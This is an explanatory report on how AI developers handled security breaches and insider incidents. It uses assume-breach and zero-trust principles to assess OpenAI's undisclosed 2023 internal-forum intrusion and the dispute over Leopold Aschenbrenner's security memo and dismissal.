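# How AI developers disclosed and handled security breaches and insider incidents

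## What assume-breach thinking asks of a company, and how to judge its response

Since 2023, the companies that build the largest AI models have dealt with outsiders breaking into internal systems, databases left open to the internet, employees changing live products without permission, and accusations that employees were spying. These companies include OpenAI (ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude), Google (Gemini), xAI (Grok), and the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Much of what the public learns about such an incident comes from the company that suffered it, so anyone judging how bad it was also has to judge how the company behaved. One standard for this is the computer security principle "assume breach", which means designing systems and responding to incidents as if an attacker may already be inside.

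### What an AI developer has to protect

A model's weights are the numbers learned in training that determine how the model behaves, so whoever copies them has the model. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), the research organization RAND called them the crown jewels of an AI company because they embody the computing power, data and research that went into training. RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief avoids that expense but still needs the model's architecture (the structure that engineers fix before training), which the weights may reveal, and enough computing power to run the model. RAND put the cost of that computing power at under half a cent for roughly 750 words of output. The developer's usage limits and monitoring no longer apply to the copy.

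The weights of a leading model fill terabytes of storage, so a company has some chance of noticing if someone copies them out. Research secrets, often called algorithmic secrets, are far smaller. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a later RAND study, uses the term "algorithmic insights" for the techniques and design know-how that materially improve AI systems. As a measure of their value, the study reports that better algorithms halved the computing power a language model needed to reach a fixed level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. Such knowledge sits in code, documents, messages and people's heads, and it can leak through a conversation or a glimpse of a screen. An intruder who reads only staff discussions may therefore take something valuable without reaching the weights, which is directly relevant to the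 2023 intrusion into OpenAI's internal forum.

User data differs from a developer's other assets because a leak mostly harms people outside the company. Users type medical worries, business plans and unpublished code into chatbots, and the developer may store these alongside names and e-mail addresses. Users cannot guard against fraud or embarrassment until someone tells them their data has leaked.

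Finally, the system prompt contains the developer's standing instructions to a chatbot, which users normally do not see. Controlling who can edit it matters more than keeping it secret, because anyone who can change a few lines can alter how a product answers millions of people within minutes, without copying or stealing anything.

### Kinds of incident, and kinds of telling

An intrusion is access to a system by someone who broke in or used stolen or misused credentials. An exposure is data left readable to people who should not see it, whether or not anyone is known to have read it. An insider incident is harm or unauthorized action by someone to whom the company gave legitimate access.

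The distinctions matter because each kind of incident leaves a different gap in the evidence. After an exposure, it is usually unclear whether anyone accessed the data, and only a record of connections to the database can settle that. An insider's downloads may look exactly like normal work. An intruder with a stolen password also looks like an employee, at least until someone notices that the real employee wasn't working at the time. The categories can also overlap. An engineer who leaves a password in public code creates an exposure, which becomes an intrusion when a stranger logs in with that password.

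Notification means telling particular parties about an incident, such as affected customers, a regulator or the police, and the law sometimes requires it. Public disclosure means the company itself tells the public. A company can notify its customers without disclosing the incident publicly, or tell only its staff. A newspaper report based on anonymous sources doesn't count as disclosure by the company.

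### The meaning of "assume breach"

Companies long relied on a firewall to keep strangers out, and anyone who got past it could move about freely. In *Zero Trust Architecture*, a guide from the US standards institute NIST, Rose, Borchert and colleagues (2020) compare this to an airport, where passengers go through one checkpoint and everyone in the boarding area then counts as trusted. Attackers who get past the checkpoint can move from one machine or account to the next, which security engineers call lateral movement. Under the alternative, "zero trust", a company puts checkpoints as close as possible to each thing worth protecting and checks every request, wherever it comes from. Rose and colleagues say that machines on a company's own network should "always act as if an attacker is present".

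The US National Security Agency (NSA) lists "assume breach" as one of three guiding principles of zero trust, alongside "never trust, always verify" and "verify explicitly". NSA's *Embracing a Zero Trust Security Model* (2021) tells organizations to operate on the assumption that "an adversary already has presence within the environment", to deny access by default, and to log and inspect activity. NSA's *Zero Trust Implementation Guideline Primer* (2026) uses almost the same wording. For the same principle, Microsoft's *Zero Trust Deployment introduction* tells organizations to "minimize blast radius and segment access", where the blast radius is everything that one successful attack can reach.

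A company that assumes breach should do two things, and it can do one while failing at the other. It should build its systems so that a single compromised account reveals little. After an incident, it should treat the worst plausible explanation as a real possibility until evidence rules it out.

### Designing for the account that will fall

Assume-breach thinking relies mainly on three measures. Least privilege gives each person or program only the access needed for its work. Segmentation divides the network so that breaking into one part does not give an attacker access to the others. Logging records who accessed what, and when.

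The system NSA describes runs a check each time someone requests a file. It compares the user's identity, the device and circumstances such as location, time of day and the user's past behavior with the policy for that file, then grants or refuses access and logs the decision. A thief with a stolen password but an unfamiliar laptop would be refused, whereas on an older network the password alone would often have been enough.

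A harder case is an attacker who controls an employee's device, or who is an employee. NSA reasonably treats the two together, since both have a valid login on a recognized machine. On a traditional network, such a person can map the systems, gain more privileges and spread until they can reach "vast stores of data." Under zero trust, they can still log in, but they can reach only what their role allows, and monitoring software looks for unusual behavior. NSA concedes that "a level of compromise occurs" even then, but the design limits the loss and shortens the time to detection.

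Brass-Gershovich and colleagues make compartmentalization the central principle for guarding AI developers' research secrets, so that fewer devices hold an insight and fewer people know all of it. The live product needs similar discipline. NSA's 2026 guidance calls for continuous logging and inspection of all configuration changes. Although the agency had ordinary corporate systems in mind, an edit to a chatbot's system prompt is surely a configuration change.

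Restricting access to a secret lowers the chance of losing it, even if each account remains as easy to compromise as before. Suppose a hypothetical developer has 1,000 accounts, each with an independent 0.5% chance of being compromised in a year. The chance that at least one is compromised that year is 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 99.3%. If every account can read the secret, the company should plan on losing it. If only 20 accounts can read it, the chance that at least one of those is compromised is 1 − 0.995²⁰, or about 9.5%.

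The second figure, 9.5%, somewhat understates the risk. Attackers seek out the people who know the most, and if each of the 20 accounts carried a 2% risk, the chance would rise to about 33%. It is also doubtful that the accounts' risks are independent, since one flaw in a shared login service could open all 1,000 at once. Most importantly, the 9.5% figure holds only if an intruder in one of the other 980 accounts cannot reach any of the 20. Without segmentation, the risk rises back towards 99.3%. Even on the original assumptions, it reaches about 63% over ten years, so a well-designed company still needs to know how to behave when a breach happens.

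All this takes money and patience. The NSA warns that administrators may tire of denying access by default and always assuming a breach. Rose and colleagues expect most organizations to run a mixture of old and new designs while they convert. The strictest levels of protection in the study by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include isolated facilities and limits on researchers' travel, which would change how a laboratory works. An incident at a company that has not reached such a level does not by itself prove negligence.

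### Responding as if the worst may be true

The official texts concentrate on architecture but also cover response. The NSA wants organizations to be ready to quickly assess damage, control it and recover. In its example of a hijacked device, it treats the credentials as "malicious until proven otherwise". The same rule can reasonably be applied to a whole incident.

Suppose a company finds that a stranger has read an internal message board. The intruder may have been a curious individual who got into one application, looked around and left. A worse possibility is that the board is only where the intrusion was noticed, and the intruder has already used passwords or technical details from it to reach other systems, perhaps on behalf of a government. A company that assumes breach must act on the worse possibility, even if it doesn't believe it, until it has grounds to drop it. That means canceling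 the credentials the intruder could have seen, preserving logs before they expire, and searching the systems the board could have led to.

"We have found no evidence of further access" is weak reassurance if the company kept no records that would have shown such access. A company without logs can't rule out much, so its response depends on how it designed its systems before the breach. The investigation can be limited to plausible compromises, because one can always imagine a more capable, better hidden attacker, and a company that pursued every such possibility would never finish.

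Assume-breach thinking is part of a wider habit that the security writer Bruce Schneier described in *The Security Mindset* (2008). He wrote that engineers think about how to make things work, while security people think about how to make them fail. His example was a toy ant farm whose buyers send the maker a card with their address to receive live ants. Schneier noticed that a buyer could write anyone's address on the card and the maker would send ants there.

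Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, took the idea further in *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017). He describes ordinary paranoia as imagining attacks and blocking them one by one, and security mindset as distrusting the assumptions your safety depends on. An ordinarily paranoid programmer hides the password file in a special place. A better programmer stores only a scrambled form of each password that nobody can readily reverse, so the system stays secure "even if somebody does read the disk". Assume breach turns that attitude into a standing procedure by dropping one assumption, that the intruder is still outside. The attitude is also useful after an incident. A company's claim that no customer data was taken may depend on the logs being complete and on the intruder having used only the account that investigators found, and either assumption could be false.

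### Five questions for any case

A company's conduct in an incident comes into focus through the same five questions each time.

1. Who detected it? Discovery by the company's own monitoring is some evidence that the monitoring works. If word came from a customer, a journalist or an outside researcher, the company may have missed other incidents that no outsider happened to find.
2. How long did detection take? The clock starts when the access or exposure began, which is often earlier than the date in the company's announcement. A long interval gives an intruder time to spread, and some logs may have expired before anyone looks at them.
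3. Whom did the company tell, and when? Staff, directors, affected users, regulators, police and the general public may each hear at a different time, or never.
4. What evidence supports the company's account of the damage? A statement that names the systems examined and the period covered by the logs is worth more than an assurance that the incident was limited.
5. What changed, and can outsiders verify it? Anyone can inspect a document that a company has published. A promise of stricter internal review has to be taken on trust unless an independent auditor reports on it.

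The evidence behind the answers varies in strength. A company knows its own systems best but has the most to lose by being candid. Anonymous sources may have seen what they describe, but readers cannot judge their motives. A criminal charge states what prosecutors believe they can prove, and the accused may still contest it. A court finding comes after a judge or jury has considered the evidence, but it settles only the matters before the court.

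A company can have good reasons to stay silent about a breach. While investigators are still tracing an intruder, a public statement may prompt that person to destroy evidence or switch to another way in. If the flaw remains open, a precise description shows other attackers how to exploit it, and the company may have to wait for a supplier to fix it. RAND accepts that AI companies have security information that they "cannot effectively or responsibly communicate externally", though it was writing about threat models and defenses in general. It adds that a purely internal process is a problem when a company's responsibility extends beyond its own finances.

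These reasons for withholding details no longer apply once the investigation closes or engineers fix the flaw, and even before then they seldom justify withholding everything. A company can tell users to change their passwords without explaining how the thief got in. It can also say that it is withholding details and why, so that outsiders know what to ask about six months later.

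## The 2023 intrusion into OpenAI's internal forum

In early 2023 someone broke into OpenAI's internal messaging system and copied details of the company's technology from employees' discussions. OpenAI told its staff and its board, but not the public or the police. The public learned of the intrusion on July 4, 2024, about fifteen months after the staff did, from a New York Times story based largely on two anonymous sources. Whether OpenAI's silence was defensible depends on its executives' reported reasons and on how much they could have known at the time.

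### What the sources establish

According to the Times story, which the Honolulu Star-Advertiser reprinted as *Hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that China could, too* (2024), the intruder took details from an online forum where employees talked about OpenAI's latest technologies. The two sources said the intruder did not get into the systems where OpenAI houses and builds its models. Executives told employees about the incident at an all-hands meeting in San Francisco in April 2023. They also informed the board but decided not to tell the public. The company did not contact the FBI or any other law enforcement agency.

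The Times described its sources only as two people familiar with the incident. Readers cannot tell whether these people had investigated the intrusion, taken part in the executives' decision or only attended the meeting. The newspaper was also suing OpenAI and Microsoft over copyright at the time, as it acknowledged in the story.

OpenAI has confirmed part of the account on the record. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former employee who had sent the board a memo about weak security, had publicly criticized the company, and its spokesperson Liz Bourgeois replied to him through the Times. She said that OpenAI had "addressed" the incident and told the board about it before Aschenbrenner joined the company. Her statement did not specify what the intruder took or how OpenAI had addressed the incident.

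In November 2026, Reuters reported in a story carried by NDTV that the intruder had taken details about GPT-4, the model OpenAI released in March 2023, but it gave no separate source for that claim. OpenAI told Reuters that the intruder had accessed only channels open to the whole company on Slack, a workplace chat service. Reuters did not give the month of the break-in, so it is not certain that it was describing the incident in the Times story, though that is the most likely reading.

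Some of the coverage in 2024 made the loss sound smaller than the original story did. ITPro's *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach* (2024) said the intruder was not believed to have exposed any algorithms. The Times did not make that claim. It reported the theft of "details about the design" of OpenAI's technologies, and a description of a model's design can convey an algorithm without including any code. The photo caption in The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), a shorter version of the Times story, is more careful, saying that the breach revealed internal discussions but not the code behind the company's systems.

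### Customers and partners lost no data

The one direct reason the two sources gave for not telling the public was that the intruder had stolen no information about customers or partners. This is a respectable reason, because prompt disclosure of a breach mainly helps outsiders protect themselves, and here they apparently had nothing to protect. OpenAI seems to have applied this reasoning consistently, since in March 2023 it publicly disclosed a ChatGPT bug that had exposed users' data.

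However, the claim's reliability depends on OpenAI's records. Employees at any company mention customers and partners in chat, so to rule out a loss, OpenAI would have needed to know which channels the intruder opened and what those channels contained. A log of sign-in times alone would not show this. OpenAI has not said what its logs recorded.

Even if the claim is true, it settles only whether customers and partners needed a warning about their own data. Other AI developers also had an interest in the breach, since they might have faced the same intruder or someone using the same method. Microsoft had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI and was building products on its models, so a leak of GPT-4's design could affect its business even if no Microsoft files were taken. Neither the Times nor Reuters reports whether OpenAI told Microsoft.

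### A private individual with no known government ties

According to the two sources, the executives saw no danger to national security in the incident, since they took the intruder for a private individual and knew of no link between that person and any foreign state. The Times gave no basis for this belief, although it is the only reported consideration that bears on the decision not to call the FBI.

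Several kinds of evidence could have supported OpenAI's belief that the intruder was a private individual. The intruder might have contacted OpenAI to boast or demand money, which would be unusual for a spy. Investigators might have traced the connection to a named person, or found that the intruder used clumsy methods and ordinary tools. If OpenAI had evidence of this sort, its belief may have been reasonable.

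A finding of "no known ties" is weak evidence unless investigators looked hard and were likely to find any ties that existed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that investigators start out thinking there is a 20% chance that a government was behind an intrusion, and that their inquiry would uncover a real link 30% of the time and never report a false one. If they find nothing, the chance of a government link falls only to (0.2 × 0.7) / (0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8), or about 15%. If the inquiry would uncover 90% of real links, finding nothing would lower the chance to about 2%.

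A company investigating alone is closer to the weak inquiry. It can study its own logs, but it cannot compel a hosting company or an e-mail provider to identify a customer, and it does not see the intelligence that governments collect on foreign hacking groups. The FBI can compel those companies and has access to much of that intelligence. OpenAI went without the FBI's help, apparently because it already believed that no foreign government was involved, though that help was the best suited to testing the belief. Assume-breach thinking favors asking the FBI, since that is an obvious way to get evidence that could rule a government out.

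The line between private and state-backed hackers is also less clear than the executives' reasoning implies, since the same person can work independently at one time and for a government at another. ITPro quoted Ilia Kolochenko, a cybersecurity lawyer and chief executive, as saying that "state-backed cybercrime groups and mercenaries" were aggressively targeting AI companies. A foreign attack was also plausible, since Microsoft's president had testified to Congress in June 2024 about Chinese hackers who used his company's systems to attack federal networks.

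Even if the executives were right that the intruder was acting alone, a foreign government could still have obtained the material. The intruder could have sold the details, posted them on a forum or had them stolen from a laptop. A company that knows who took information can infer something about the motive, but little about where the information ended up. OpenAI could have felt safe on this point only if it knew that the intruder had kept no copy, or if the details were worthless to a rival.

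The stolen details were probably far less valuable when the Times published its report in July 2024 than when OpenAI's executives decided not to involve the FBI. Researchers led by the research group Epoch AI estimated that, from 2012 to 2023, better algorithms halved the need for computing power about every eight months. If that pace continued, a developer using the latest methods in July 2024 would have needed only about a quarter of the computing power that the methods of April 2023 required. This loss of value may have limited the eventual harm, but it does not justify the executives' decision, because the material was newest when they made it. It also weakens the case for OpenAI's later silence, because a company worried about drawing attention to fresh secrets has less to fear a year later.

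### The systems that build the models stayed closed

According to the Times story, the intruder never reached the systems where OpenAI houses and builds its AI. The story includes this in its description of the incident, and the sources did not present it as a reason for silence. It is plainly relevant to the decision to stay silent, though. If it is correct, the intruder could not have copied the model weights or tampered with a model in training, which would have been the worst outcome.

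To know that the intruder had not reached its training systems, OpenAI would have needed records of access to those systems for the whole period of the intrusion, and some assurance that the intruder had not used a second account or deleted traces. A chat forum is a good starting point for a wider attack because staff paste passwords and access keys into messages, link to internal documents and mention which colleague runs which system. An intruder who has read a few months of those conversations can write a convincing message to the engineer who runs the system they want to reach.

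The only public description of OpenAI's response is the word "addressed", which could mean anything from a single password reset to a month-long investigation. That leaves unclear whether OpenAI canceled the exposed credentials and searched the systems mentioned in the channels, as an assume-breach approach requires.

Reuters also gives some reason for caution about OpenAI's view of its own systems. Three people familiar with the company's practices told Reuters that OpenAI had not regularly reviewed the security of its internal tools, including the sandboxes (isolated environments) in which researchers test new models. Employees often modified these tools, and nobody consistently checked the changes for security problems. OpenAI says it now reviews its internal tools regularly. Reuters did not tie the missing reviews to early 2023, so they cannot show that the intruder got further than OpenAI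 believed.

### What a company-wide channel reveals

OpenAI said the intruder reached only company-wide channels, which suggests that the restrictions on other channels worked. But if Reuters is right that the intruder took details about GPT-4, then OpenAI kept those details where every employee could read them, and so could anyone who took over a single employee's account. Least-privilege access would have limited those details to the people who needed them.

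The significance of the intrusion depends largely on what the details were. A company-wide post might announce a launch date or celebrate a test result, which would not be reckless. It might also explain how a team solved a training problem. OpenAI did not publish GPT-4's size or training method when it released the model, so an outsider could have learned something new from even a fairly casual technical conversation.

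Five people familiar with OpenAI's practices told Reuters that the company also used to keep much of its research documentation on Slack and on GitHub, a code-storage service, and that some employees worried about what a determined intruder could find there. Most of the code sat in a single repository, or monorepo, where anyone with access could see the details of projects unrelated to their own work. OpenAI replied that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories under strict controls, and that the monorepo contains no model weights.

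According to OpenAI and one of Reuters's sources, the company has since restricted access to sensitive work. This is the most relevant change on record, but neither gave a date for it or connected it to the 2023 intrusion, and outsiders cannot check how far it goes. Slack remained a valuable target for attackers. *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security* (Frenkel, Volz and Freedman, 2026) reported that an outside researcher who helped break into OpenAI's systems in 2026 said the break-in could have given him full access to employees' Slack messages.

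OpenAI was so open internally partly because, as Reuters notes, both it and Anthropic tried to preserve the research culture of universities, which helps attract staff and produce ideas. A researcher who can read about another team's failed experiment may save weeks of work. The Times pointed out that federal and California law forbid OpenAI to exclude people because of their nationality, so the company could not respond to fears of Chinese espionage by refusing to hire Chinese nationals. Matt Knight, then OpenAI's head of security, told the newspaper that the company needed the best minds and that this "comes with some risks". But if a company can't select staff by nationality, it becomes more important to limit what each role can read, and a forum open to all staff has no such limits.

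### The case for keeping quiet

OpenAI's executives told the whole staff and the board of directors, which oversees management, about the intrusion. This was fairly candid for a private company that had lost trade secrets.

Such a company also has ordinary commercial reasons to avoid publicity. Announcing a breach alerts competitors that valuable material has been stolen, which may prompt some of them to look for it, and encourages other hackers to try the same target. If the stolen material concerns only the company's own designs, the company bears most of the direct loss, and outsiders have less claim to be told than if their medical questions had been stolen.

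People in the industry also did not think the models of the day were especially dangerous. The Times wrote in July 2024 that there was not much evidence of a significant national-security risk, citing studies by OpenAI, Anthropic and others which found that AI was not significantly more dangerous than search engines. Asked whether it could be hugely harmful if someone else got hold of her company's latest technology, Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, said, "No, probably not". She was speaking more than a year after the intrusion, about newer models. OpenAI's executives can hardly be blamed for seeing little danger in April 2023 when experts still saw little in 2024.

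Amodei also said a theft might "accelerate something for a bad actor down the road", though she called this speculative. That possibility is relevant here because the intruder took knowledge about building models, not a finished model, and such knowledge helps a rival with the next system as well as the current one. After the April meeting, some OpenAI employees likewise feared that a country such as China could steal technology that was then mostly a tool for work and research but might one day endanger American security.

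On balance, the arguments support OpenAI's decision not to make an announcement in April 2023. They do much less for its decision not to tell the FBI. A confidential report to investigators alerts no competitor and embarrasses nobody in the press, and it would have put the "private individual" theory in front of people equipped to test it. It would have had some cost, since investigators ask for documents and staff time, and a company cannot be sure that a report will stay confidential. Against a possible theft by a foreign government, that seems a modest price. (Whether any law required a report is a separate question.)

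The internal checks were also weaker than they look. In November 2023 the board dismissed chief executive Sam Altman, who soon returned alongside a very different set of directors. Warren and Trahan (2024), a senator and a representative, noted in an August letter to Altman that three of the four directors who had voted to remove him lost their seats. Much of the board that had heard about the intrusion was therefore gone within a year, and there is no public record of what the new directors learned about it.

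OpenAI's contracts had routinely barred departing staff from criticizing the company for life, and those who broke this term risked losing their equity. Whistleblowers who complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission in July 2024 also alleged that employees needed the company's consent before disclosing confidential information to federal authorities. This allegation is not a finding, and no source reports that these terms delayed news of the intrusion. Still, telling several hundred people about a breach is a poor safeguard if they believe they may not report it to the FBI.

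### Washington's questions in the summer of 2024

OpenAI was already changing how it oversaw security when the Times story broke. It announced a Safety and Security Committee in late May 2024, and SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Appoints Former NSA Director Paul Nakasone to Board of Directors* describes the committee's task as making recommendations on safety and security decisions across all the company's projects. On June 13, three weeks before the story, OpenAI (2024) announced that Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led the National Security Agency and the military's Cyber Command, was joining the board and the committee.

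No source indicates that these steps were a delayed response to the intrusion or preparation for the news of it. OpenAI said it appointed Nakasone because cybersecurity was growing more important as AI advanced, and it spoke of protecting its training supercomputers, its model weights and its customers' data. It did not mention the intrusion. The appointment did give the board a member experienced in assessing foreign hacking, expertise that would have been useful in April 2023.

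*Security issues plague OpenAI as scrutiny increases* (Morris, 2024) covered the Times story alongside a flaw that an engineer had pointed out two days earlier. The ChatGPT app for Mac stored users' conversations unencrypted, so a hacker with access to the computer could read them. OpenAI quickly patched the app. The engineer had described the flaw publicly and anyone could examine the app, but nobody outside OpenAI could examine how it had handled the intrusion.

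On July 22, five members of the U.S. Senate (2024), led by Brian Schatz of Hawaii, sent Altman a letter with twelve questions about safety and employment practices. They listed the Times story among the reports that had prompted them to write, and cited it again beside a question about how OpenAI would stop "malicious actors or foreign adversaries" from stealing its models, research or intellectual property. They also asked whether employees had raised concerns about cybersecurity. They did not ask how the intruder had got in, what he had taken, or why OpenAI had told neither the public nor the FBI. Only OpenAI could answer those questions, and a letter from senators was one of the few things that might have made it feel obliged to do so.

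OpenAI replied on July 31 through its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says 'Dedicated' to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024), Kwon renewed a promise to devote 20% of the company's computing resources to safety research, said that OpenAI would not enforce its non-disparagement agreements except where they were mutual, and pointed to the new committee's review of its processes. The article does not mention the intrusion.

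The reply did describe reporting channels that staff could use after another intrusion. Warren and Trahan quote Kwon's statement that in March 2024 OpenAI had opened an "Integrity Line" where staff could report concerns anonymously, and that its handbook now made clear that employees could report to any government agency. An employee who disagreed with a decision not to call the FBI could therefore contact the bureau directly. Warren and Trahan asked how many reports the line had received, how many had reached the board and whether anyone had suffered for making one.

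### What is still unknown

Nobody has publicly explained how the intruder got in. A stolen password, a malicious message to an employee and a flaw in the chat software would each require a different repair, so outsiders can't judge whether OpenAI fixed the right problem. It is also unclear who noticed the intrusion and whether OpenAI's own monitoring detected it.

The length of the intrusion is also unclear. The Times placed it in early 2023 and the staff meeting in April, so OpenAI knew about the intrusion by April, but the Times gave no date for the first access. In a few hours, an intruder could search the forum for a handful of terms, but in a few weeks they could read much of the archive and follow conversations as they happened.

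The Times and Reuters describe what the intruder took only as "details," which could mean a rough idea of GPT-4's size or a usable description of how OpenAI trained it. The harm would be very different in the two cases. The intruder's identity is also unknown, as is the evidence for OpenAI's belief that the person had no government ties.

OpenAI could supply most of this missing information without helping an attacker. GPT-4 is several generations old, the company says it has restricted access to sensitive work, and a short account of the entry method, the dates and the logs investigators examined would reveal little about its present defenses. On November 2, 2026, a few days at most before Reuters published its report, OpenAI announced a "security sprint" in which an outside firm, Cathedral, would use OpenAI's models to look for weaknesses in OpenAI's systems. The sprint may well uncover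 current flaws, but it cannot show what happened in 2023.

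## The dispute over Leopold Aschenbrenner's security memo

In 2023 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher at OpenAI, gave some of its directors a memo warning that the company could not keep its secrets from foreign governments. He worked on the "superalignment" team, which OpenAI had set up to find ways of controlling AI systems smarter than people. OpenAI fired him in April 2024. He says he would have received only a warning if not for the memo, but OpenAI says his concerns did not lead to his departure.

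### Two accounts of a dismissal

Aschenbrenner gave his account in a June 2024 podcast interview, Dwarkesh Patel's *Leopold Aschenbrenner*. He said he had written an internal memo about OpenAI's security, which he thought was "egregiously insufficient" to stop foreign actors from stealing model weights or key algorithmic secrets. He showed it to a few colleagues and a couple of members of leadership, who mostly called it helpful. After a "major security incident" a few weeks later, he shared the memo with a couple of board members.

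Aschenbrenner said it was clear within days that leadership was very unhappy with him, apparently because the directors had pressed management about security. The human resources (HR) department gave him an official warning for sharing the memo with the board. An HR employee told him that worrying about espionage by the Chinese Communist Party was racist and unconstructive.

In spring 2024 an OpenAI lawyer questioned Aschenbrenner about his views on AI progress, the right level of security and the role of government. The lawyer also asked whether he and his team were loyal to the company, and what he had done in November 2023, when the board dismissed Sam Altman. Aschenbrenner was one of the few employees who had not signed a letter calling on the board to resign. OpenAI then went through his digital records and dismissed him for leaking.

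The alleged leak was a 2023 brainstorming document about the safety and security measures OpenAI would need on the path to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do anything the human brain can do. Aschenbrenner had sent it to three outside researchers for feedback. When he and others pressed OpenAI to say what was confidential in it, the company pointed to a line about planning for AGI by 2027–2028 and not setting timelines for preparedness. OpenAI also called him unforthcoming because he did not at first remember who he had sent the document to, and it objected to his policy conversations with outsiders. He says OpenAI told him it was firing him rather than warning him "because of the security memo".

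OpenAI has said much less. It did not respond when the newsletter Transformer requested comment for *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board* (2024). A month later, OpenAI spokesperson Liz Bourgeois told The New York Times that the company appreciated the concerns Aschenbrenner had raised and that raising them "did not lead to his separation". She added that the company disagreed with many of his later claims about its work, including his descriptions of its security. Her published remarks do not mention an HR warning, but this proves little because companies seldom discuss an employee's disciplinary record in public.

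### What other people confirm

Later reporting supports the outline of his story but not his account of the conversations at its center. *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* (2026), a Reuters story, gives the memo's title as "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab" in the copy on NDTV, citing three people familiar with the matter. *How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher turned a viral AI prophecy into profit* (Goldman, 2025), a Fortune profile, confirms the date of the firing and OpenAI's official reason.

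| Point | Who supports it |
|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner wrote a security memo in 2023 | Three people who spoke to Reuters; OpenAI accepts that he raised security concerns |
| Board members received the memo | The Times, as reprinted in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser, and Reuters |
| HR warned him for sharing it with the board | His word alone |
| An HR employee called worry about Chinese espionage racist | His word alone |
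| OpenAI fired him in April 2024, giving leaking as the reason | Goldman and the Times |
| The leak was the planning document | His report of what OpenAI told him |
| He had removed anything sensitive, and such sharing was normal | His word alone |
| OpenAI told him that the memo made the difference between a warning and a firing | His word alone; OpenAI denies that his concerns led to his departure |

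Aschenbrenner said he had since spoken to a few dozen former colleagues and that all of them thought the firing was "insane". But they were reacting to his account, so their agreement adds little support to it.

Aschenbrenner's incentives give reasons both to believe his account and to doubt it. He says he turned down equity worth close to a million dollars because accepting it meant signing an agreement that would have limited what he could say. Giving up that much money to speak freely is some reason to take his account seriously. But he gave the interview on the day he released a long series of essays on AGI and national security, while launching an investment firm built on the same ideas. Being known as the man OpenAI fired for warning about China probably helped him with the readers and investors he wanted to reach.

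### One incident or two

The sources seem to differ on whether the memo came before or after the breach. According to the Times story, Aschenbrenner sent the board a memo after the forum intrusion, which OpenAI's staff heard about in April 2023. On the podcast, he said the memo came first and the incident a few weeks later.

Aschenbrenner says that writing the memo and sending it to directors were separate events, which would resolve much of this conflict. The Times dates only the sending. He could have written the memo, learned of an incident and then gone to the board, and the Reuters account also fits that order. Some retellings obscure this possibility. Fortune (2024), for example, wrote that the breach "led" Aschenbrenner to send the memo, which could suggest that he also wrote it in response.

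OpenAI's account of when Aschenbrenner joined conflicts with the claim that he passed a memo around the office a few weeks before the forum intrusion. In the longer version of the Times article, which the Honolulu Star-Advertiser printed, Bourgeois says that OpenAI addressed the incident and told the board about it "before he joined the company". If that is right, he did not yet work there when the memo was supposedly passed around. The shorter version in The Star leaves out Bourgeois's statement, so its readers would not see the conflict.

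Aschenbrenner's exact start date is not on record, but he probably joined OpenAI in spring or early summer 2023. Goldman writes that he arrived "just months after" the November 2022 collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose charitable fund had employed him, and that he joined the newly launched superalignment team. OpenAI announced that team in July 2023. Aschenbrenner also told Patel that he was "right before my cliff" when he left. A cliff is the date when a new employee's first equity vests, commonly after one year. If OpenAI's cliff was one year, he had worked there for slightly less than a year by April 2024, so he started no earlier than April 2023 and probably not long after. That timing is consistent with OpenAI's statement that the board already knew about the intrusion, but it does not prove the statement, because the Times does not say when the board was briefed.

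These three claims therefore cannot all be true as stated. Aschenbrenner says he circulated the memo inside OpenAI a few weeks before the incident. OpenAI says it told the board about the forum intrusion before he joined. The Times says the incident he alluded to on the podcast was the forum intrusion.

If the Times matched Aschenbrenner's remark to the wrong event, OpenAI had a second serious incident in 2023. If Bourgeois was wrong about when he joined or when the board heard, there may have been only one, and his order of events could be correct. He may also have misremembered the order or spoken loosely. If he wrote the memo in the summer, soon after joining, and heard about the spring intrusion some weeks later, he might well have said a year afterwards that an incident "occurred" after he wrote it.

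The remaining evidence doesn't show which of these possibilities is correct. Bourgeois said Aschenbrenner had mischaracterized "this incident", among other things, which suggests that OpenAI also took him to mean the forum intrusion, but she may simply have been answering the Times about the incident in its story. A footnote to the words "major security incident" in the interview transcript says that an item previously linked there was not the incident he meant, but doesn't identify the right one. Reuters says that he shared the memo with some board members later in 2023, after the hack, but the gap could be weeks or many months.

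OpenAI also told TechRepublic, for *OpenAI Secrets Stolen in 2023 After Internal Forum Was Hacked*, that it had "identified and fixed the underlying issue", as it had informed its board and employees in 2023. This is slightly more than it told the Times, since it implies a specific flaw that engineers could repair, but it does not clarify the dates.

The evidence establishes one intrusion in 2023. No source describes a second incident later that year, which would be serious because it would mean OpenAI had kept a whole breach from the public. Loose wording by one of the parties is the simpler explanation. OpenAI could probably clear this up by publishing Aschenbrenner's start date and the date it briefed the board.

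### Warnings from other employees

Reuters reports that some employees were raising security concerns before OpenAI launched ChatGPT in late 2022, which was before Aschenbrenner joined the company. Five people familiar with the matter said that employees took these concerns to top leaders and the board, according to the story on NDTV. Some of the employees concluded that management cared more about keeping pace with Google and Anthropic than about security. They argued that outsiders, including foreign governments, could obtain sensitive information about OpenAI's technology relatively easily.

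The sources' main complaint was that ordinary employees had broad access to code and research documents. They described the monorepo as dense and complicated, which may once have deterred some attackers. A company that assumes attackers will get in would not have relied on that complexity for protection. AI agents can now sift through that much material, so the complaint has become more serious even if the access rules stayed the same.

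Will DePue, a researcher who resigned in April 2026, explained it more bluntly on X, writing that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security" while competition is so tense. He was referring to the whole industry, and the trade-off is real, since every extra check on access slows someone's work. Aschenbrenner had made a similar complaint about OpenAI in 2024, telling Patel that managers would call security their top priority but not prioritize it when basic measures required serious resources or trade-offs.

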